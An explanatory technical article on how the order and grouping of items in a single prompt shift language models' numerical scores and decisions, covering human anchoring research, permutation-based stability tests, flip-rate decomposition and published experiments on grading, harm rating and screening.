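# Order Sensitivity and Anchoring When Language Models Are Asked for Numerical Scores

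## What it means to ask a language model for numbers

Direct numerical elicitation means asking a language model to state a number for an item, such as a grade for an essay, a price for a product or a difficulty rating for a task. Suppose a teacher puts ten short essays into one prompt and asks a model to rate each from 0 to 100. The fourth essay gets 72. The teacher then shuffles the essays, changes nothing else and asks again. The same essay is now ninth and gets 65. A score is order-sensitive if reordering the items is enough to change it.

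Those figures are invented, but real gradings behave in much the same way. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, grade short science answers. One student had written "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". A human grader marked this correct, and so did the model when the prompt contained no other answers. With 24 other answers in the prompt, the model graded it "partial" in two random batches and "correct" in a third, each time giving its verdict a probability of at least 0.85. Rewording the instruction in the first of these batches made no difference.

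A joint prompt, like that one, holds several items and asks for a number or verdict on each, while a single-item prompt holds only one. Each item in a joint prompt has a slot (first, second and so on), and its neighbours have a membership (which items they are) and an order. A permutation is one ordering of a fixed set of items, so changing the permutation changes slots and neighbour order but never membership. Xie and Alanwar's three batches differed in slot, order and membership at once, so their example shows that an item's neighbours can matter, but not how much of the change came from order.

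### Who asks for scores

Grading is the most familiar use of numerical scores from language models. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) concerns models that score a student's mathematical solution against a reference answer and a rubric. This requires absolute scores, because knowing that one proof is better than another doesn't determine how many marks it earns. Social scientists use models to place texts on a scale; *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses data on grandstanding and on the negativity of advertisements. Companies that train models also use a model to score candidate training examples, then keep the top-scoring fraction.

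People also ask models to estimate quantities they could measure but can't afford to. One example is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Its creator had no money to pay people for timed attempts, and instead asked four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) how long a typical human researcher would need. The models' answers for the 17 tasks differed widely, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The true times are unknown, but the creator's own guesses for three of the tasks, made before looking at the models' answers, were lower by a factor of about three for the easiest target score and eight for the hardest.

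Each prompt asked for five estimates per task, one for each target score from 25% to 95%, in ascending order. A model therefore wrote its estimate for the highest target after writing estimates for the four lower ones. If this order affected the estimates, it could have done so for every model, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal the effect.

### Four ways of asking

Researchers usually sort the methods into pointwise, listwise and pairwise. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines pointwise rating as assigning an absolute score on a fixed scale, listwise ranking as producing an ordering directly, and pairwise ranking as building an ordering from choices between two candidates. Studying order effects also requires separating pointwise scores by whether the prompt contains one item (a single-item prompt) or several (a joint prompt), because only a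 joint prompt has a list of items to shuffle.

Take the ten essays again:

- Single-item scoring takes ten requests, each of which repeats the instructions, and yields ten numbers on whatever scale the prompt sets.
- Joint scoring takes one request and yields numbers of the same kind.
- Ranking the whole list also takes one request, but it gives order only, with no indication of whether the gap between two essays is wide or narrow.
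- Pairwise comparison, which asks which of two essays is better, takes n(n − 1)/2 requests if every pair appears once. That is 45 for ten essays and 4,950 for a hundred. Each answer is a bare choice, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then turns the choices into scores that have meaningful intervals but no natural zero.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), rating conversations directly on a set of features took 2,400 calls, against 32,000 for pairwise comparison. Putting several items in one prompt reduces the cost further. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of social-science annotation by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items saved more than 80% of token costs and lost less than two points of accuracy. This works well for anyone who needs only the average, but it is less reassuring for anyone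 who needs the individual scores, because shifts that push some items up and others down can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

Direct scores seem to carry more information than a ranking. Readers of a 0–100 rating may treat its intervals as equal, so that the step from 60 to 70 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Hours and dollars also support ratios, since zero hours means no time and eight hours is twice four. But a model's output takes this form whether or not its judgement is that precise. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score 15,406 responses one at a time. On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. By the researchers' measure of effective resolution, the scale was equivalent to one with 7 to 12 equally used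 levels. Order effects on such a scale will tend to look uneven, because a slight shift in the model's judgement may disappear in the rounding or may move the score to the next multiple of five.

Direct scoring, unlike pairwise comparison, also needs a defined scale, because ratings from separate calls must be comparable. The feature-discovery researchers had to tell the model which population of replies the 0–10 scale referred to and push it away from the middle, because otherwise the ratings clustered between 5 and 7. In a joint prompt, the model can compare each item with the others, which seems to avoid this problem, but the other items then affect each score.

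### Why order can matter at all

A language model writes its answer from left to right, one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. For a joint prompt with k items, write x for the whole prompt, with the items' texts in the order given, and y_t for the number that the model writes for the item in slot t. If the answer lists the numbers in slot order, its probability factorises as

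$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_k \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor on the right is the probability of one number given all the texts in the prompt and all the numbers already written. The model scored the teacher's fourth essay after reading all ten essays and writing three scores in the first prompt, but after writing eight scores in the shuffled one. A single-item prompt has only one factor, which is conditioned on one essay and no earlier scores.

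The formula shows two ways neighbouring items can affect an item's score. Xie and Alanwar call the effect of the neighbours' texts the text channel, and the effect of the model's own earlier answers the verdict channel. Order can affect scores through either channel. Shuffling the items changes which scores come before a given item. It also changes how the model processes the texts, because in the usual design the internal representation of each passage depends on the passages before it but not on those after it.

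None of this proves that order matters. A model could in principle base each score only on the item being scored. Its scores would then be separable, meaning that an item's score would not depend on its position or on the other items presented with it. Nothing in the architecture enforces separability, so experiments are needed to determine how close a given model comes to it on a given task.

### Four effects that look alike

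The drop from 72 to 65 has several possible explanations, and the teacher cannot choose among them from two runs.

A change in scores after the list is shuffled may be random variation. Models often sample their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs. Setting the model to pick the likeliest word every time removes most of this variation, but not quite all, because small numerical differences arise when a server processes many requests together. Xie and Alanwar had to allow for these differences. Running the unshuffled list several times shows how much the scores vary when the order stays the same, which helps separate noise from the effect of order. The feature-discovery study obtained a second set of direct ratings by asking again with the features in a different order. That is a sensible way to get a replicate, but the gap between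 the two sets contains both run-to-run noise and any effect of the reshuffling.

Position bias is a systematic tendency to favour or disfavour whatever is in a given slot. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) studies it in models choosing among job candidates and among colours for a child's room. The bias stays with the slot when the item moves, and Gondara and colleagues use this to separate it from real preference in comparisons of two responses. Let v be the verdict, measured as a margin in favour of whatever is in slot A, q the model's preference for a particular response, and b its preference for slot A. The verdict is v₁ = q + b when that response is in slot A and v₂ = −q + b when it is in slot B. Half the sum of the two verdicts gives the bias, and half the difference gives the preference. On identical inputs, two of their models favoured slot B and the third favoured slot A, so a correction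 for one model can make another worse.

An anchor is a number already in view that pulls a later estimate towards itself. If the teacher's third essay got 95, anchoring would raise the fourth essay's score. Contrast would lower it, because a decent essay looks poor next to an excellent one. Excellent essays usually get high scores, so the two effects can partly cancel, and a score that hardly changes when the essays are shuffled is weak evidence that neither effect is present. Separating them requires changing the neighbour's score while keeping its text, or changing its text while keeping the score. If the model instead judges each essay against the whole set of ten, contrast will have the same effect in every order, and only changing which essays are in the set will reveal it.

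### Anchoring in people

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Students given five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while another group, who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1, gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms and then adjust too little.

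Later psychologists have proposed other mechanisms. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that an anchor makes people think of the features of an item that fit the anchor. A low price for a bus trip, for example, brings to mind hard seats and diesel fumes. This claim about human memory may not hold for a language model, but researchers can use the same experimental design on one. They keep the item fixed, change the number shown, and check whether the estimate moves with it.

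The closest human parallel to a joint prompt is a survey that asks for one rating after another. In *Modeling Anchoring Effects in Sequential Likert Scale Questions*, Hitczenko (2013) called the pull of each rating on the next "sequential anchoring". He analysed a survey in which about 3,100 Americans rated eight payment methods on five-point scales, with the list in one of six randomly assigned orders. His model treats each answer after the first as a weighted average, y_j = w·x_j + (1 − w)·y_{j−1}, where x_j is the respondent's own view of the item and y_{j−1} is the previous answer. With w = 1 there is no anchoring. The estimates of w averaged 0.92 and were lowest for cost and security, which Hitczenko considers the most ambiguous of the six qualities in the survey.

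A weight of only 0.08 on the previous answer shifted some averages noticeably. Cheques came straight after cash in all six orders, and cash scored very well on cost. The average cost rating for cheques was 3.86, almost level with the 3.92 for payments by bank account number. With the estimated anchoring removed, the figures became 3.65 and 3.94. The six orders were enough to detect the anchoring, but since cheques never followed anything else, their correction depends on the statistical model used to estimate it.

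Laboratory studies suggest that a person's previous answer is a weaker anchor than a number brought up by the question. In the standard experiment on previous answers, which *Variations on anchoring* (2019) revisits, estimating a wolf's weight shifts people's next estimate, of a giraffe's weight. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had 512 people compare 13 objects with random numbers between 1 and 1,000 and then estimate the objects' sizes in metres. Moving the random number from the bottom of its range to the top raised the estimate by about 234 metres. An equal difference in the participant's preceding estimate raised it by about 35 metres, and it is uncertain whether that smaller effect would hold for other objects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, similarly finds a large average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, but little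 or none for numbers that people merely happen to see. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, found a somewhat similar effect in pricing, where people judging a series of items drifted towards the price they had just given.

One experiment with people bears on whether rankings are safer than scores. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The anchor shifted the prices but hardly changed their order, with more than 95% of the students valuing the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above an ordinary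 one.

Other groups have repeated this experiment with mixed results, and one direct attempt found no significant effect on any of its six products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran new versions, pooled their data with data from earlier ones, and concluded that the effect is real but varies in size. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, reports a moderate effect across 53 studies, smaller than the early ones suggested.

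Even if the effect is reliable, the reassuring half of Ariely and colleagues' result may not carry over to a list of scores. Each of their students had a single anchor for all six products, which could push every price in the same direction. In a joint prompt, each item follows a different sequence of numbers. Yoon and colleagues still found anchoring in an experiment that gave people a different anchor for each product. Under those conditions, a high anchor on one item and a low anchor on the next can reverse their order.

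## Testing stability by shuffling the list and plotting the spread

The teacher who got 72 and then 65 for the same essay can find out how much the essay's score varies by shuffling the list many times instead of once. Only the order changes, while the essays, instructions, scale and model settings stay the same.

1. Choose K, the number of orders to try, and draw K random permutations. Ten essays have 3,628,800 possible orders, so K will be a tiny sample of them. Three essays have only six, and the teacher can run them all.
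2. Run the joint prompt once for each permutation, in a fresh conversation so that no scores from an earlier run are in view.
3. Record each score against the essay it belongs to, whatever slot the essay was in.
4. Draw one box per essay from its K scores. The line inside the box marks the median, the ends of the box mark the lower and upper quartiles, and the whiskers reach to the lowest and highest scores. (Some software stops the whiskers at one and a half box lengths and plots anything further out as separate points.)

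The wider an essay's box, the more its score varies with the order of the list. If two essays' boxes overlap, a single run can't show which is better, because another order might well have reversed their ranking.

Published tests use from a handful of orders to a few dozen. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) uses six per question for models that read images as well as text. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten for models that score search results, and *PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026) uses 32 for lists of 16 news summaries. With six or ten scores per item, the quartiles are rough, so it helps to draw the individual points over the box. Whiskers tend to lengthen as K grows, since more runs give more chances of an extreme score, so two plots are comparable only if they use the same K.

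Frohmann and colleagues split a list of 100 search results into five prompts of 20. Shuffling all 100 before the split changes which results share a prompt as well as their order, so a test of order alone has to shuffle within each prompt.

### A three-item example

Suppose three items have true values of A = 20, B = 50 and C = 80. A model gives the first item its true value, and each number after that is 0.7 of the item's true value plus 0.3 of the number just written. This is Hitczenko's rule for survey answers, with a much heavier weight on the previous answer than he found. In the order A, B, C, item B gets 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41, and C then gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 41 = 68.3. The six orders give these scores:

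| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 41 | 68.3 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 53.6 | 62 |
| B, A, C | 29 | 50 | 64.7 |
| B, C, A | 35.3 | 50 | 71 |
| C, A, B | 38 | 46.4 | 80 |
| C, B, A | 31.7 | 59 | 80 |
| Mean | 29 | 50 | 71 |

If we take the quartiles as the middle values of the lower three and upper three scores, A's box runs from 20 to 35.3, B's from 46.4 to 53.6 and C's from 64.7 to 80. Each item's six scores span 18 points, but the ranges don't overlap, and all six orders rank the items correctly. One run would be enough to get the ranking, but not to tell whether A is worth 20 or 38.

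Averaging over the orders removes the scatter but leaves the scores compressed. The means are 29, 50 and 71, so the gap between A and C has shrunk from 60 to 42. More runs would not help, because the existing runs already cover every possible order.

The same compression occurs in a list of any length. Let x_i be the true value of item i, x̄ the mean true value of the n items in the list, and w the weight on the true value. Item i comes first in 1/n of the orders, and there it gets x_i. In the others, the number just written is a mixture of the other items' values, and over all orders it averages out to their mean, (n x̄ − x_i)/(n − 1). The average score is therefore

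$$\frac{1}{n}x_i + \frac{n-1}{n}\left[w x_i + (1-w)\frac{n\bar{x} - x_i}{n-1}\right] = w x_i + (1-w)\bar{x}.$$

With w = 0.7, every item ends up 30% closer to the mean of the list.

The boxes overlap if A's true value is raised to 45 and B and C stay the same. A's scores now run from 45 to 55.5 and B's from 48.5 to 59. A scores higher than B in two of the six orders, B-C-A and C-A-B. These are the only orders in which A comes straight after C, whose high score pulls A's score up. A teacher who happened to use one of them would rank A and B wrongly and have no reason to suspect it.

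Overlapping boxes can also make a ranking look less stable than it is. If one essay gets 40, 50 and 60 in three runs and another gets 45, 55 and 65 in the same runs, their boxes overlap even though the second essay is five points ahead every time. A box plot doesn't show which scores came from the same run, so for any two items that matter, plotting the difference between their scores within each run is also useful.

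Frohmann and colleagues summarise the stability of a whole ranking with a single number. It uses Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 when they agree on every pair of items, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They average τ over all pairs of permutations and compute

$$\tau\text{-PSI} = \frac{1 - \text{mean } \tau}{2}.$$

When there are no ties, the index is the average share of item pairs that two orders rank differently. It is 0 in the original example, although every score moves by up to 18 points, and 0.18 when A is raised to 45. The index therefore suits people who use only the ranking. Frohmann and colleagues warn that it can't replace checking decisions based on the scores, such as which documents pass a cutoff.

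### Why an average or a single run hides the problem

A single run gives one score per item and doesn't show how much that score would change if the list were shuffled. Reporting only the mean across runs also hides this variation, since A's mean of 29 could come from six scores of 29 or from six scores between 20 and 38.

Accuracy across a whole set of items can hide even more instability. Suppose a model makes pass-or-fail decisions on 100 essays in two different orders and gets 20 wrong each time, so its accuracy is 80% in both runs. If it gets the same 20 wrong, no decision has changed, but if the two sets of errors don't overlap, 40 have. In Xie and Alanwar's general formula, the share of decisions that differ is e_A + e_B − 2e_AB, where e_A and e_B are the error rates in the two runs and e_AB is the share of items wrong in both, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

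Frohmann and colleagues trained five models to score search results. The models ranked results almost equally well, within 0.010 of one another on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. But when the researchers shuffled the results and applied a cutoff to the scores, the sets of documents that passed overlapped by 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model. Ranking quality alone would not have shown which of the five were more stable.

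### Controls

To account for run-to-run noise, the teacher can run one fixed order as many times as there are permutations and plot the resulting boxes beside the shuffled ones. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* makes a similar correction by defining the order effect as the rate of changed answers across permutations minus the rate across repeated runs in the same order. For scores, the teacher would subtract variances rather than box widths. If an essay's standard deviation is 5 points under shuffling and 3 under repetition, and the two sources of variation are independent, order contributes a standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4 points.

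Yamamoto and Kuroki ran this comparison on Jev, a model that gives a probability for each of five score levels. Jev scored 16 summaries of a news article in one prompt, for each of 100 articles. Rankings from an order and its exact reversal had a Kendall correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.93 for repeated runs of the same order. Reversing the list swapped the ranking of about 21% of the pairs of summaries, while rerunning the same order swapped about 4%, so most of the change here came from order rather than noise.

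Without this control, instability is hard to interpret. No published study seems to draw box plots of direct scores from shuffled lists and then turn to pairwise comparison because of them. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) comes closest. It asked a model 20 times for a full ranking of a dataset's features and judged the results unstable, with an average Kendall correlation between runs of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.69 on another. Rankings built from pairwise comparisons reached 0.85 and 0.77, and the paper adopted the pairwise method. The figures show that direct ranking was unreliable for as few as five or seven features, but because they come from repeated runs, they don't show that the order of the features was the cause.

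Trivial changes of wording provide another baseline. If changing a few irrelevant words moves the scores as much as shuffling does, the model is fragile in general, not especially sensitive to order. Xie and Alanwar renamed the item labels (m0 instead of c0), reworded the instruction, and generated the same prompts one at a time to measure the numerical noise from processing many together. On their two harder tasks, the largest of these baselines changed 4–8% of decisions, while a new random batch changed 11–22%. Yamamoto and Kuroki added harmless sentences such as "Take your time and weigh each candidate fairly" when Jev scored summaries one at a time. The additions moved its scores about as much as simply repeating the scoring did.

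#### Balanced or random orders

Random permutations may put an item in the first slot four times and never in the last. A balanced set of orders avoids this. The simplest way to build one is to rotate the list, moving the first item to the end each time, until every item has been in every slot once. But rotation keeps the same items next to each other. In the three-item example, the rotated orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Whenever B isn't first, it comes right after A, which lowers its score. B's average is 45.8 instead of 50, even though B has been in each slot once.

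Adding the rotations of the reversed list fixes this for three items, because the two sets together make up all six orders. Yamamoto and Kuroki's 32 orders follow this plan, with 16 rotations of a random order and 16 of its reversal. In a list of 16, though, each item still has the same two items beside it in nearly every order. The Williams design, used in trials where each patient receives several treatments in turn, is better because every treatment also follows every other equally often.

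In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) compared balanced and random orders, using ten judgements per item for each. They were reordering the descriptions of the score levels in the instructions, and each prompt held only one item to score. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found no detectable difference between balanced and random orders in agreement with human ratings. For the models that gained from averaging over orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. This result is encouraging for random orders, but a list of items may need a different number of them, since a list can have many more items than a scale has levels, and each item adds its own score.

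#### Plotting by slot

To look for position bias, the teacher can group the same scores by slot. Since some essays are better than others, she subtracts each essay's mean score from its scores, then draws one box per slot. If the box for the first slot sits above the rest, the model gives higher scores to whichever essay comes first.

The Friedman test checks whether scores differ between slots by more than chance would produce. For each item, the tester ranks the slots from lowest score to highest, then adds up each slot's ranks over all the items and compares the totals. Xu and colleagues used the test and found that the order of the criteria in a prompt affects the scores. The test requires a score for every item in every slot, which is a good reason to use balanced orders. It also assumes that the items are independent. Items in a joint prompt may not be, so the p-value is only approximate.

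The Friedman test can miss large order effects when they cancel across items. In the three-item example, the average score is exactly 50 in each of the three slots. A scores 20 when it is first and 33.5 on average in either later slot, while C scores 80 when it is first and 66.5 later, so A's rise cancels C's fall. The slots' rank totals are also equal, so the Friedman statistic is zero, even though every item's score moves by up to 18 points.

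Yamamoto and Kuroki's data look much like this. Effects of position that were the same for all summaries made up only 2.7% of the variance caused by order. Another 93% was an interaction between order and summary, so the same change of order raised some summaries' scores and lowered others. A flat slot plot therefore rules out little more than a uniform preference for some slots. A grid with a row for each item and a column for each slot would reveal the pattern in the example, as would a plot of each score against the number written just before it. In that plot, the points for each item lie on a line with slope 0.3, leaving out the runs in which the item came first. In a real model, the text of the preceding item could also produce such a slope, because good texts tend to get high scores.

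### What the box plot leaves out

Frohmann and colleagues write a score as the sum of the item's average over all orders of a fixed list and a residual that depends on the particular order. The box plot displays the residual, so it can't show whether the average is right.

The plot therefore can't show an error that is the same in every order. A model that gives every essay 70 produces boxes with no spread. The compression in the three-item example is also hard to spot, because medians of about 30, 50 and 70 look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the true values. Scoring each item alone and comparing the result with its average in the joint prompt can reveal such errors. Frohmann and colleagues call the difference the width effect. If the model in the example gives A its true value of 20 when A is scored alone, A's width effect is 9 points.

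*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies a similar check to a prompt with several criteria. Models rated one business venture on ten criteria from 0 to 100, either in ten separate prompts or in a single prompt with ten fields. The researchers tested for a difference in means between the two sets of scores and computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They recommend asking for each criterion separately if the ratings need to be independent. However, a gap between joint and separate scores doesn't show which set is closer to the truth. Testing that requires items with known values.

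Shuffling also can't show how an item's score depends on which other items are in the list, since every permutation contains the same items. When A's true value rose from 20 to 45 in the example, B's average over all six orders rose from 50 to 52.5 because the mean of the list had gone up, although B itself had not changed.

### Separating order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar provide a framework that covers all of these effects. They describe an item's context by its slot s, its membership N and the order ω of its neighbours. They call a grader separable if no change of context alters its scores. They also define a weaker property, separable decisions, which allows scores to change as long as they never cross the line between yes and no. A model that gives an essay 72 in one order and 65 in another is not separable, but it has separable decisions if the pass mark is 50 and no change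 of context moves any essay across it.

A flip is a change in such a decision between two versions of the prompt. Let p be the probability that an item gets a yes in a randomly chosen context. Two independent contexts can produce a yes then a no, or a no then a yes, each with probability p(1 − p), so the probability of a flip is 2p(1 − p). An item that gets a yes in 90% of contexts flips 18% of the time, and one that gets a yes in half of them flips 50% of the time, which is the maximum. Averaging over all items gives the expected flip rate between two random ways of dividing the items into batches. Apart from numerical noise, this rate is zero only if the decisions are separable.

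Flip rates from different studies may not be comparable, because some count a flip if any of several runs disagrees. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* counts flips this way over its six orders. For the item that passes 90% of the time, the chance of at least one disagreement is 47% among six independent runs, compared with 18% for two. Frohmann and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over pairs of permutations, so their rate doesn't depend on how many permutations they draw.

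To find out where flips come from, Xie and Alanwar change some parts of the context and hold the others fixed. Let f(C) be an item's score or decision in context C, and let C^(R) be the same context with the parts in the set R drawn afresh. They measure

$$G(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(C) - f(C^{(R)})\right)^2\right],$$

which equals the average variance that remains when everything outside R stays fixed. For a yes-or-no decision, the squared difference is 1 if the decision flips and 0 otherwise, so G is half the flip rate. Four versions of the prompt are enough to separate the components. The flip rates in this table are invented:

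| Change to the item's context | Components it includes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same slot, same neighbours in a new order | order | 10% |
| Whole batch in a new order | order, slot, interaction | 13% |
| Same slot, new neighbours | order, membership, interaction | 14% |
| New random batch | order, slot, membership, interaction | 16% |

Membership contributes 16 − 13 = 3 points and slot contributes 16 − 14 = 2. Order contributes 10, which leaves 1 point for the interaction between slot and membership, the extent to which an item's neighbours matter more in some slots than in others. The box plot corresponds to the second row, so it includes everything except the 3 points for membership, which voting over permutations can't remove.

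"Order" here includes numerical noise and any variation in the effect of the neighbours' order that depends on the slot or on who the neighbours are. "Slot" includes effects that differ from item to item, whereas the 2.7% position effect reported by Yamamoto and Kuroki is uniform across items. In the three-item example, the uniform slot effect is zero, but slot accounts for 63% of the variance by Xie and Alanwar's definition, because A rises and C falls when they move out of the first slot. A large slot component in one study can therefore be consistent with a tiny position effect in another.

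To measure the effect of order alone, Xie and Alanwar held the items in five of the 25 slots in place and shuffled the rest. In the first slot, where the model has not yet written any verdicts, only 4% of decisions changed, against 10–12% in the other four fixed slots. Their original analysis gave the first slot a fifth of the weight instead of a twenty-fifth, which made order look less important than it was and membership more important. They corrected this by reweighting the slots.

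### Why small shifts in scores flip many decisions

A shift of a point or two sounds harmless, but it can change a surprising number of decisions. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a threshold model. Behind each yes or no is a latent score, a continuous quantity that nobody observes directly, and the decision is yes when this score exceeds a threshold. Latent scores vary mostly because the items differ, and partly because the context does. Let D be the context's share of the total variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, the probability of a flip between two contexts is

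$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}.$$

When list order accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions flip, and this rises to 14.4% when order accounts for 10%. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of order's share of the variance, so a tenfold increase in that share produces about 3.2 times as many flips.

The teacher's essays show where the square root comes from. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the pass mark is at the median. If context contributes 1% of the variance, its standard deviation is a tenth of 15, or 1.5 points, and an essay's scores in two contexts differ by about 1.7 points on average. An essay flips only if the pass mark falls between its two scores. Near the median of a normal distribution, each point of the scale contains about 2.7% of the essays, so about 1.7 × 2.7%, or 4.5%,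 will flip. The number of flips depends on the typical distance between an essay's two scores, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the context effect and therefore to the square root of its variance.

When the pass mark is away from the median, fewer essays score close to it, so fewer decisions flip. With a pass mark one standard deviation above the median, the same 1% share flips about 2.7% of decisions. Because the flip rate scales roughly with the square root of the context's variance, halving the flip rate requires cutting that variance to about a quarter.

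Accuracy is a poor warning sign of instability, partly because it responds to context differently than individual decisions do. Xie and Alanwar consider AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Under a threshold model, context lowers AUROC roughly in proportion to its share of the variance, but it flips decisions in proportion to the square root of that share. When the share is small, its square root is much larger, so many decisions can change while AUROC hardly changes.

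The model assumes that context adds the same amount of variance to every item, which isn't quite true. Xie and Alanwar graded each item in fifteen random batches, and the share of items without unanimous decisions was 1.8 percentage points higher than the model predicted. This suggests that context matters more for some items than for others. A plot with one box per item can at least show which items are sensitive to order, which an overall flip rate can't do.

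## Experiments that reorder or regroup the items in a prompt

Xie and Alanwar provide the most detailed evidence on how a list changes its items' verdicts. For each of three tasks, they had language models grade the same 2,000 items repeatedly in different batches. In the harm task, the models rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as harmful if it reached the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, they marked short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and only "correct" counted as a pass. In the star task, they guessed a Yelp review's star rating from its text, and four or five stars counted as positive.

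Each model judged every item alone and then in three random partitions, each splitting the 2,000 items into 80 prompts of 25. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters did all three tasks, and four with 14 to 32 billion did only the harm and grading tasks. The table gives the percentage of decisions that differed between two partitions. The baseline is the largest effect produced by any of the three trivial changes described in the previous section, such as renaming the item labels.

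| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: baseline | Grading: new batches | Grading: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
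| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 |

New batches changed about one decision in seven for the five smaller models and one in ten for the four larger ones, roughly two to three and a half times the baseline rate. Numerical noise explains little of this, since generating the prompts one at a time changed only 0.5–2.1% of the smaller models' decisions. The grading prompt included the statement that "each answer is graded on its own", but this was not enough to prevent the changes.

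A model's verdict on an item was less likely to change in a batch if the model was confident when it graded the item alone, but it could still change. Qwen3-4B gave "correct" a probability of 0.97 when it graded the student's answer about the range of tolerance alone, yet changed its verdict to "partial" in two batches. On harm and grading, verdicts flipped between partitions for 6–21% of the items that a model was sure about when it graded them alone, compared with 14–38% of the items it was unsure about.

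Smaller batches helped only somewhat. With five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the models made on single items, compared with 12–23% with fifty items.

Star ratings were far more stable. New batches changed 2.9–3.9% of decisions, at most two percentage points more than the baseline. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar had decided to call the effect general only if the excess over the baseline was at least two percentage points even at the lower end of its confidence interval. All five smaller models met this criterion on grading and none did on stars, so the researchers limit their claim to judgements with real ambiguity. Few reviews leave much doubt about whether the customer was happy. The models' AUROC (the chance that they rate a positive item above a negative one) was 0.96 on stars and 0.72–0.83 on the other two tasks.

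The ratings were less stable than the decisions. Regrouping the reviews into new batches changed the number of stars the model wrote for 16–21% of them. Around four-fifths of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cutoff, such as from four stars to five. These didn't affect the decision, but they do change the data for anyone who uses the ratings as numbers.

### How much comes from order, slot and membership

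Xie and Alanwar used the method from the previous section to find out what causes the flips. The ranges below cover the five smaller models on harm and grading.

| Component | Share of flips | Share of the latent variance due to context |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 62% to 80% | 42% to 69% |
| Slot | 5% to 17% | 9% to 32% |
| Membership | 0% to 14% | 1% to 25% |
| Interaction of slot and membership | −2% to 16% | −7% to 18% |

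True shares can't be negative, so the negative estimates are sampling error. Averaged over models and tasks, order contributes about 56% of the variance, but order alone produces about 73% of the flips. The share of flips is larger because flips grow with the square root of the variance, and the square root of 0.56 is 0.75.

The first estimates of the effect of batch membership were imprecise, and for GLM-4-9B on harm the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Xie and Alanwar later graded each batch in nine different orders and estimated more precisely that membership explained 11–22% of the variance, clearly above zero for all five models on both tasks. The arrangement of items within a prompt still had a larger effect than which items shared the prompt.

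### Screening papers and judging search results

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) found similar instability in screening, the stage of a systematic review at which someone reads titles and abstracts to decide which papers to include. They had two models screen 6,642 papers from five software-engineering reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

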